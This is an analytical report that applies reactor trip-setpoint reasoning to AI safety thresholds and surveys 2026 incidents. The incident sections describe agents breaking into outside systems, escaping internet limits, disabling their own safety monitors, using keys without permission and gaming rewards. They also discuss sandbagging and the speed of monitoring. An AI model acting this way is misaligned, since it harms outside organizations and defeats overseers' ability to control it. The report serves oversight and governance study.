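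The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for an AI as they get longer for a person, and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The frontier models of 2024 were passing through the easy region, so part of the fast growth since then may come from the scale. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

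Ramez Naam objects more broadly that METR's tasks have answers a computer can check, while real work is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than METR's chart does, and that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on the chart would imply. If he is right, a trigger tied to METR's scale could halt development long before a model was dangerous.

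OpenAI's own figures support him on the length of the horizon but are less clear on its growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The October results suggest a 50% horizon of about three hours, far below the roughly 16 hours METR's chart had reached by May. But agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the horizon had more than doubled if the mix of tasks stayed the same. Fitting METR's kind of curve to the four percentages gives between 1.5 and 2.3 doublings in seven months, or one every three to five months. METR's scale may therefore overstate the horizon for real research several times over and still show the growth rate about correctly, at least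 near the 50% level.

METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026, with a new set of longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker where success depends on judgment. AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful.

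### Evaluation intervals and buffers

The first company policies accounted for the pace of AI progress by measuring computing power. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to evaluate a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) and at least every three months. The company aimed for a sixfold buffer between the capability level that triggered action and the dangerous level, so a model whose effective compute grew fourfold between two tests would still have a margin of 1.5 times. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a sixfold increase would take about nine months, so quarterly tests would leave about six months for testing, deciding and halting.

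OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed to evaluate models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Anthropic later lengthened its evaluation interval from three months to six. A longer interval reduces the margin, and faster growth reduces it further.

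Like an anticipatory trip, a compute trigger responds to a cause of capability gains before the gains occur, so it misses gains that have other causes. Better prompts, tools and fine-tuning can make a finished model more capable without much extra compute. Triggers based on elapsed time are meant to catch these gains.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the most advanced ones, combines both methods. Developers would run a full evaluation at every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months. They would also publish early warning scores, below which they are confident that a model has not reached the hazardous level. If they could not confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that their security was adequate for the model, they would halt development. If a model improved without extra compute,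 6.9 months (six months plus four weeks) could therefore pass between its crossing a trigger and the halt.

Preparing safeguards takes much longer than stopping. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes an "adaptation lag", in which safety and governance measures fall behind changing capabilities. It estimates that most safety practices take over two years to prepare. The next table shows what each of these delays implies.

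| Delay between crossing the trigger and completed action | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months (invented example) | 0.64 of the limit | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 6.9 months (METR's template, time interval only) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 24 months (preparing new safeguards) | 0.09 | 0.016 | 0.003 |

If capability doubles every four months, a developer that needs two years to build its safeguards has to start when models are at one sixty-fourth of the limit. On the invented scale with a limit of 160 hours, that is a horizon of 2.5 hours, which the frontier models METR measured passed in 2025. The same trigger can't be used for both preparing and halting, and most of the difficulty is in preparing. Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action".

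Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to leave a margin for capability gains after an assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people get around. They choose the size of the margin themselves. In a reactor trip setpoint, the first would be an allowance for delay and the second an allowance for instrument error.

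Anthropic currently relies more on periodic judgment than on a fixed compute buffer. It issues risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In the August 2026 report, the company rated the risk from automated AI research as low, but its best task-based evaluations had saturated, meaning the models scored too close to the top for the tests to tell them apart, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

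### Triggers on the rate of progress

AI systems now help to build their successors, so capabilities may grow at an increasing rate. A trigger based on that rate would respond to the increase without anyone having to agree on what level of capability is dangerous. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a research note that the organization calls rough, sets the danger level at AI that makes a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. Software progress means gains from better algorithms, data and tools rather than more computing power. For example, if the compute needed to train a given model had been halving each year, at triple speed it would fall to an eighth each year.

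Forethought proposes a warning level for AI companies, set at twice the usual speed of progress. Companies that reach it should pause unless they have protective measures such as strong security and outside oversight. A company reaches the warning level if it makes three years' worth of progress in 18 months or less and AI plausibly caused the speedup. If AI very likely caused it, a year's worth of progress in six months is enough. Companies would measure their progress every two months. Forethought chose the 18-month window so that a few lucky months would not set off a false alarm.

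Averaging over an 18-month window makes the measured speed of progress lag behind the current speed, much as filters delay a reactor's temperature signals. The lag matters most when the speed is rising fast. The table assumes that the speed grows steadily.

| Speed of progress doubles every | Actual speed when the 18-month average reaches 2x | Actual speed when the 6-month average reaches 2x |
|---|---|---|
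| 24 months | 2.6x | 2.2x |
| 18 months | 2.8x | 2.2x |
| 12 months | 3.2x | 2.4x |

In the last row, progress passes the 3x danger level before the long window triggers the warning, even without counting the two-month measurement interval. The short window works in all three cases. Forethought recognized that its first warning would fail if progress accelerated suddenly, so it proposed a second, based on whether AI can do a set of research tasks by itself. If a model failed at least half of ten tasks, for example, the AI company could argue that it would not greatly speed up research. If it passed, the company would pause while a few employees tested how the model affected their productivity.

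Anthropic's policy has a similar threshold, at which AI has helped double the pace of improvement, so that one year brings as much progress as two years at baseline. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the threshold applies when the company comes to "observe or expect" the doubling. Including expected doubling serves the same purpose as lead compensation, since it lets the company act on a forecast instead of a late reading.

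METR tested how close Anthropic was to the threshold, using the company's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on an index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range was 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with much uncertainty. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks, which could exaggerate the speedup, and that progress in the baseline years may have been unusually slow.

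The estimate rose as newer models entered the data. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave a figure of at least 1.5x in September, then 1.7x when it released Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. Estimates based only on public models lag by the time between training and release.

METR's interval also bears on Forethought's numbers. Its upper end, 2.8, is about 1.5 times the central estimate. If a measurement may understate the true value by that factor, a company would need to act at a reading of about 2.0x to be sure of acting before 3x, even if the halt were instantaneous. The gap between 2x and 3x therefore covers the measurement error and leaves no margin for delay. The comparison is rough because the two groups use different baselines and measures, but reactor engineers would not use one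 margin to cover both measurement error and delay.

On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15, though METR agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low. METR calculated that figures in the private version of the risk report implied a speedup of 1.97x, but most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. If they had, recognition took 118 days, which is almost a whole doubling at a four-month doubling time, and any decision or halt would have taken further time.

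In an earlier version of its filing, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward, and on November 2 it added that this had already happened. Outsiders can't check the forecasts behind the November 10 decision, because the company redacted much of the evidence from METR's report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speedup could show others how to go faster. That may be true, but it leaves the public without the equivalent of a calibration record for the trip signal.

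OpenAI set its limit much higher. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, AI self-improvement became "Critical" either when an AI research agent reached superhuman ability or when, for several months, a model generation's worth of improvement took a fifth as long as in 2024. Critics object that both conditions come too late. If "several months" means six, a company would have made two and a half years' worth of progress at 5x before meeting the second condition, plus whatever it made while accelerating to that speed. With a baseline doubling time of seven months, that is nearly a twentyfold increase in the time horizon. The critics add that OpenAI did not define a model generation precisely enough for outsiders to measure it.

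Anthropic's 2x threshold would have a similar delay if the company waited for a full year of doubled progress. That year would bring two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, or about an elevenfold increase on the same baseline. The word "expect" in the threshold removes most of this delay, but the company must then rely on forecasts.

A rate trigger also misses steady growth, as the high flux rate trip misses a slow rise in power. A company that improved its models 1.9 times as fast as before for ten years would never reach a 2x trigger, so it would still need a trigger on the level of capability. OpenAI has suggested another measure of pace: how well its models predict text after their initial training. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published its own trend and called on others to do the same. This measure would be harder to saturate than a set of tasks, but it is unclear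 how a given gain in prediction translates into dangerous ability.

### Breakout time and conditional pauses

Under a proposal published in September 2026, governments would choose a breakout time and then work out which AI capability to allow. The breakout time is how long a skilled, well-funded group would need to get from permitted models to gravely dangerous ones, such as systems that could improve themselves without human help or enable an attack with a novel virus. This reverses the trigger formula, which starts with a capability and works out how much time remains. The proposal borrows from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb.

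The proposal recommends a target breakout time of two to three years. This margin is meant to absorb error, so that if an estimated three years turned out to be one, governments would still have time to act. With a four-month doubling time, a breakout time of two years corresponds to 1/64 of the dangerous level, and three years to 1/512. Limits on chips would help by slowing growth. If they lengthened the doubling time to 12 months, three years would correspond to 1/8 of the dangerous level.

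The proposal estimates that self-improving AI is only one or two years away at current rates, so some existing models are already inside the margin, and it suggests destroying at least two of them. The threshold would also change with circumstances. For example, if someone leaked a more efficient training method, regulators could lower the permitted capability or the amount of computing power that any group may hold. Calculated reactor trip setpoints change in a comparable way, but their inputs are pressures and temperatures, whereas an AI regulator would have to estimate what an unknown group could do with stolen or public models.

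Supporters of conditional pauses want a trigger that leaves a wide margin without halting development now. One version would halt it when a model passed 10 of 12 tests of basic autonomous abilities, such as copying itself to other computers. Its defenders think a model is very unlikely to be able to escape human control before it can pass such tests, and they expect more political support for a future trigger than for an immediate halt. Opponents reply that an unconditional pause leaves the largest margin, which matters if capability might jump. They also point out that algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so another group might reach the same level with less computing power. In response, the defenders propose to keep testing the strongest models after the pause begins and tighten the controls if capability still rises.

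Other developers would also have to stop. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a scheme for this. When a model fails a dangerous-capability evaluation, its developer pauses some of its work, and other developers are notified and pause related work. They resume only after analyzing the capability and putting precautions in place. The pause could be voluntary, contractual, run by a shared auditor or required by law. The paper identifies antitrust law as a particular obstacle, since competitors who agree to stop work may be violating it. Each step that involves another company adds to D.

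### Where the comparison breaks down

Capability rises less smoothly than pressure in a pipe. The length of task that Anthropic's best model could complete rose by a factor of about 2.25, from 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours with Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. If a model had been just under a trigger set at 0.46 of the limit, a step of that size would have taken its successor to 1.03 of the limit, past both the trigger and the limit at once. The trigger therefore has to be below the limit divided by the largest plausible step, instead of being set to allow for growth during the delay.

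Steps in capability can also occur between checkpoints, or saved versions, of the same model. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a later checkpoint, which became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. METR's template partly addresses this problem by requiring a safety case before a developer scales up a model. The developer must argue from tests and trends that the next round of training will not cross a hazardous threshold, and a third party must approve the argument. This puts the check before the step, but it depends on forecasts of abilities that no one has yet measured.

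Capability measurements also have a limited range. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set then in use. In the invented example with a limit of 160 hours, the 73-hour trigger would have been too high to measure reliably. A 16-hour trigger would have been measurable but would have come 13 months before the limit, when the example needed only 4.5 months. The amplifiers at McGuire and Catawba saturated in the same way, but they were easier to fix. Extending the AI measurements requires writing longer tasks and finding people to attempt them, and a month-long task takes up a month of an expert's time.

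Measurement errors grow near the top of the range. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour reading. The top of the interval is 5.5 times the reading, which equals nearly ten months of growth at a four-month doubling time. Allowing for both this error and the 4.5-month delay would lower the trigger for a 160-hour limit from 73 hours to about 13. With a reading of 12 hours, a cautious developer would have been almost at its trigger in February 2026, even though the 160-hour limit seems far away.

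Capability evaluations, the sensors in this parallel, are also slow. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time horizon evaluation, which includes about 1,000 runs and a manual check for cheating, and it does not measure every notable model. The assessment at Anthropic took 11 weeks. A model might also recognize an evaluation and deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Reactor engineers' error allowances have no term for this, because pressure transmitters can drift and clog but do not lower their readings to avoid a plant shutdown.

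The largest gap is the limit itself, because nobody has measured the time horizon or research speedup at which safeguards fail. For reactors, engineers have measured the heat flux at which cooling of a fuel rod fails, and they test their accident models against experiments. AISI states that its evidence can't show when AI will reach any particular threshold or how well the abilities would work against defended systems. Forethought's 3x is one author's estimate. The formula therefore can't prove that a trigger is safe, which the Summer analysts tried to do for their plant. It can show that a trigger is inadequate if the assumed limit is right, a weaker result that needs no accident model.

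Early triggers cause more false alarms, and these do more harm than spurious reactor trips. A plant that trips needlessly is usually back in service within days, whereas a developer that halts for months may lose its lead to a competitor, perhaps a less careful one. Forethought's proposed speed limits allow an exception where they would leave a company behind a demonstrably less cautious rival, and OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to lower its safeguards under certain conditions if a rival released a comparable model without them. Such exceptions make the trigger depend on what other companies do. One way to reduce the harm from false alarms is to use several trigger levels, so that a first warning could lead to more frequent tests, which shorten D, and a later one to a halt. Forethought proposes a staged response of this kind, with an investigation during a temporary pause and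 then monthly reviews of the decision for six months.

Finally, AI development has no equivalent of the control rods that fall when a reactor loses power. It continues unless people decide to stop it. The measures that Zinner lists for Anthropic's threshold are records of critical development work, security research, systematic checks of its models' behavior and reports open to outside review. None of these halts development, and the company told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". A developer could commit to stopping a training run automatically at a given result, or let an outside body decide, and either would shorten the delay.

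Even stopping a training run promptly would not reduce the capability a model has already gained. Control rods reduce a reactor's power within seconds, but a model that has passed the limit stays past it unless its developer deletes every copy, and thieves may already have copied it. A margin that would be generous in a reactor may therefore be too small for AI.

Slowing the growth in advance may be more practical than stopping it quickly. Forethought recommends that companies work out how fast they could safely advance with their current procedures and commit not to go faster. Nuclear plants similarly limit how quickly operators may raise power. If such a commitment lengthened the doubling time from four months to eight, the highest safe trigger in the example would rise from 0.46 to 0.68 of the limit, with no change in testing or decision time.

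## How long AI companies have taken to detect a problem and stop

In the trigger example, the invented developer took half a month each to test a model, decide and halt. Those durations were guesses, but they can be compared with events in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) got into real computer systems or evaded limits on their internet access. The companies' timelines show roughly how long they took to notice and to act.

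### Five timelines

The first two rows come from OpenAI's technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The details of the breach at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails that a minister tabled in parliament in November. Times are in UTC, but the Medicare dates are Australian, when it was still June 18 in the United States.

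| Incident | Event | Detection | Decision | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over an internal server | June 26 | June 27 | June 27: let the test continue | July 5: OpenAI takes the server offline |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19, 12:03 | July 19 | July 19, 17:37 (first runs) to July 29 (last copy of the model) |
| OpenAI agent reaches non-public Medicare data | June 19 | by August 12 | September 10: OpenAI tells Australia | September 15: Australia takes the portal offline |
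| OpenAI model in training evades its internet limits | September 20 | about 15 minutes later | September 20, after some confusion | September 20 (that run); by September 25 (wider pause) |
| Anthropic models reach three real organizations during tests | from April | July 23 | July 23 | July 23 |

The intervals follow from these dates.

| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to first halt | Event to telling those affected |
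|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI internal server | about 1 day | 8 days | none outside OpenAI |
| Hugging Face | 8.3 days | 5.6 hours | 9 days |
| Medicare | up to 54 days | 34 days | 83 days |
| September training run | 15 minutes | at least 2.5 hours | not reported |
| Anthropic tests | 84 to 113 days | less than a day | 88 to 117 days |

In three of the five cases, detecting the problem took longer than stopping the run. In the other two, an alarm came promptly, but the people who received it were slow to stop the run.

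### Alarms that did not stop the run

On June 27, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual network traffic. Responders traced it to agents taking a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. The agents' activity knocked out an internal server on July 4. After another alarm on July 5, OpenAI took the server offline and rebuilt it, then restarted its hacking tests on July 7. The agents were on the internet the next day and inside Hugging Face's systems on July 11, two weeks after the June 27 alarm. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

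The July 19 alarm concerned the agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems, and the company did not connect it with Hugging Face until a day later. Responders began stopping the runs 5.6 hours after the alarm. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. They also finished their test task, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs.

How long this halt took depends on which step counts as the end, as it does for a reactor trip. OpenAI had blocked new runs of the test by July 20 and reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work with that family of models. It ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible on July 25. On July 29, ten days after the alarm, it found and shut down one more saved version. Hugging Face was quicker, ending the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took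 ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the June 27 decision or the shutdown dates. Fortune (2026) reports that the company asked two safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13.

By September, OpenAI's monitoring was much faster. It flagged the September 20 run after about 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The company had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were unsure whether they should stop it. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that they stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Reactor operators use routine channel tests to look for this kind of failure in automatic shutdowns.

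### Problems that nobody was looking for

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found suspicious records and identified all three break-ins the next day, but the earliest dated from April. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic began searching its records because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had reached real organizations, or about one in 23,500. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to contact by then had not noticed anything.

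OpenAI likewise found the Medicare breach by reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face incident. The July 19 alert therefore led to the discovery of both that breach and Anthropic's break-ins. Without the alert, both delays would probably have been longer, so they are better read as minimums than as typical values.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI then waited 29 days before emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Australian staff opened the email a day and a half later and took the portal offline on September 15, 34 days after OpenAI recorded the flaw. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email.

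Detection was also slow in smaller cases. One of OpenAI's unreleased models wrote stray instructions into its own working summaries on July 18, and the company discovered this 22 days later, on August 9, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. OpenAI took ten days to find out that another model had used access keys without permission. At Anthropic, a gap in the automated filters against chemical and biological misuse went unnoticed for eleven months, according to the ai.rud.is reading of the company's August risk report.

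These delays would matter a great deal if a capability had gone unnoticed. At a four-month doubling time, a capability grows by about 36% in the 54 days that OpenAI took to record the Medicare breach, and by 60% to 90% in the 84 to 113 days before Anthropic noticed its break-ins. Growth during a halt that takes a few hours is negligible. The comparison probably overstates the danger, because companies test for dangerous capabilities on a schedule, whereas nobody was checking for these break-ins. But regular testing limits the delay only for capabilities that the tests cover. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Misalignment here means behavior that departs from what the developers intended.

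### How far the cases can be trusted

Five timelines from two companies are a small sample, and the companies chose what to publish. *OpenAI приостановила обучение своих самых мощных моделей* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months, many of them undisclosed. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes a case that OpenAI did not disclose while it dealt with Hugging Face. Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

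It is unclear which way the published times are biased. Companies may withhold the cases they handled worst, which would make the published times shorter than is typical. But a break-in that other organizations have noticed is hard to keep secret, so the published cases may also be unusually bad.

All five cases involve something models did, while a capability threshold concerns what they could do. Evidence of a break-in is fairly definite, since someone's data has moved. A test score that suggests a model is dangerous is easier to dispute, so deciding would probably take longer than in these incidents. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research supports this, since it took 118 days to recognize that models had crossed it if METR is right that they may have done so by mid-July.

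### Decisions taken before the evidence was complete

Companies have sometimes avoided the argument by acting while they were still unsure. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), meant mainly to keep people from using a model to make biological or chemical weapons and to protect it from theft. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need these safeguards, though it had not established that it was.

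On August 7, 2026, Reuters reported OpenAI's statement that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, the highest in its framework. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. It classified the model as Critical on September 1, 25 days later. A capability that doubles every four months grows by about 15% in 25 days, so acting before the classification saved that much margin.

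A company that acts while still unsure what a model can do is doing something similar to allowing for instrument error in a trip setpoint. It assumes that the model may have any capability its tests have not ruled out, so it does not have to wait for a better measurement.

These decisions are weak evidence of how long a halt takes, because both companies released their models. Anthropic released Opus 4 on the day it adopted the safeguards, and OpenAI began to release Astra two days after classifying it as Critical. They show that a company can bring safeguards forward if it has already built them. The 24 months in the earlier table would still apply to safeguards that do not exist yet.

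### What the pauses covered

Most of the pauses covered part of a company's work and ended within weeks. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of Astra's training for two weeks. The announcement came 29 days after the company traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, although the pause must have begun before the announcement. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter quotes a report that a larger run for a future model was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28.

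Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a similar account. The company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it also suspended its riskier training environments, which are simulated tasks where models learn by trial and reward. By August 31 the tests and most of this training had resumed, but some environments were still closed for review.

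OpenAI's September pause was wider, covering all training, testing and use with tools for the company's most capable models, though ChatGPT kept running. OpenAI decided on the pause within five days of the incident. It said it would not resume training the model involved.

In February, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff noticed that the model was gaming its rewards, for example by adding notes for a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned. They went further than stopping the run. They discarded three days of training and resumed from a version saved before the habit had formed. The model lost whatever it had learned in those days, so the correction lowered a capability that had already risen, as control rods lower a reactor's power. The loss was small because the staff noticed early. Discarding three months would set a company back by a large part of a model generation, and the temptation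 to keep the result would be much stronger.

### Faster monitoring

Both companies changed their monitoring after July. OpenAI now has automated monitors that read the models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) during training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitors finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The people paged are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building a system to end tests when nobody answers.

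Under the new rule, staff would have needed a reason to let the June 27 test continue, rather than a reason to stop it. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but the company made that assessment already knowing how the incident had unfolded.

The September 20 run is a better test. The monitor met its target with time to spare, but the run continued for at least two and a half hours after the acknowledgment, five times as long as the rule allows for ruling out a false alarm. That comparison assumes the alert was severe enough for the rule to apply.

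When Anthropic's new classifier for hacking tests detects an attempt to escape the test environment, it automatically blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It can respond this quickly only if it recognizes the attempt. Anthropic also found that people had been dismissing some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

Kwon told the Australian inquiry on October 6 that OpenAI now monitored models in training in real time and had recently notified New South Wales of another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. OpenAI had taken 29 days to report the Medicare breach after learning of it. But agents can disable monitoring, and Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports two such cases, on October 3 and 6, which OpenAI had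 disclosed by October 21.

### Published limits and timed drills

The deadlines that companies and governments have discussed are mostly for disclosure. In a framework published on September 16, OpenAI set targets of six business days for reporting simple cases and 12 for cases that need some investigation, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no deadline. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face incident would have been a complex case, so the targets would not have applied to the worst incident so far.

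The targets would still be a large improvement. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists cases that OpenAI discovered between May 25 and August 9 and made public with the framework 38 to 114 days later. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI security incidents, and OpenAI has told the inquiry it would support this. A reporting law would make the record less selective, but it would not require anyone to stop a run within a given time.

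OpenAI's rule of 30 minutes to notify and 30 to decide is the closest thing to a published response time for stopping. It covers only the time up to the decision to pause, and the Hugging Face shutdown continued for days after that. A fuller requirement would cover the time from the alarm until the last affected process ends, including copies on other machines, and the company would publish its measured times alongside the limit.

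OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 already called for safety drills at least once a year, and the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised exercises for emergencies such as having to pause training when a model reached a capability threshold. Neither called for the drills to be timed or the results published. OpenAI's plans after Hugging Face include automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work, which could serve as the detection half of a timed test.

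A timed drill could measure how long staff take to stop a run after someone plants a realistic false alarm without warning them. Such a drill might have revealed before September 20 that the automatic shutdown did not work and that people were unsure who should act. If a company stopped the run within an hour in each of 20 drills, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of such halts would take more than an hour, assuming that real alarms resembled the planted ones.

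To test detection, a company would have to plant records of bad behavior among ordinary ones and time how long its monitors took to find them. This would probably be more useful than timing the shutdown, since detection was the longest delay in the Medicare and Anthropic cases. The test can only include behavior that someone has thought of, and Anthropic's monitors missed the April break-ins because the company believed its test environments had no internet access.

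A drill would also provide little evidence of whether executives would stop an expensive run when a competitor was close behind, because staff lose almost nothing by halting a test run for an hour. To measure that decision too, a company would have to let its drills interrupt a major training run and accept the lost time, as plants do when they shut down to time their control rods.
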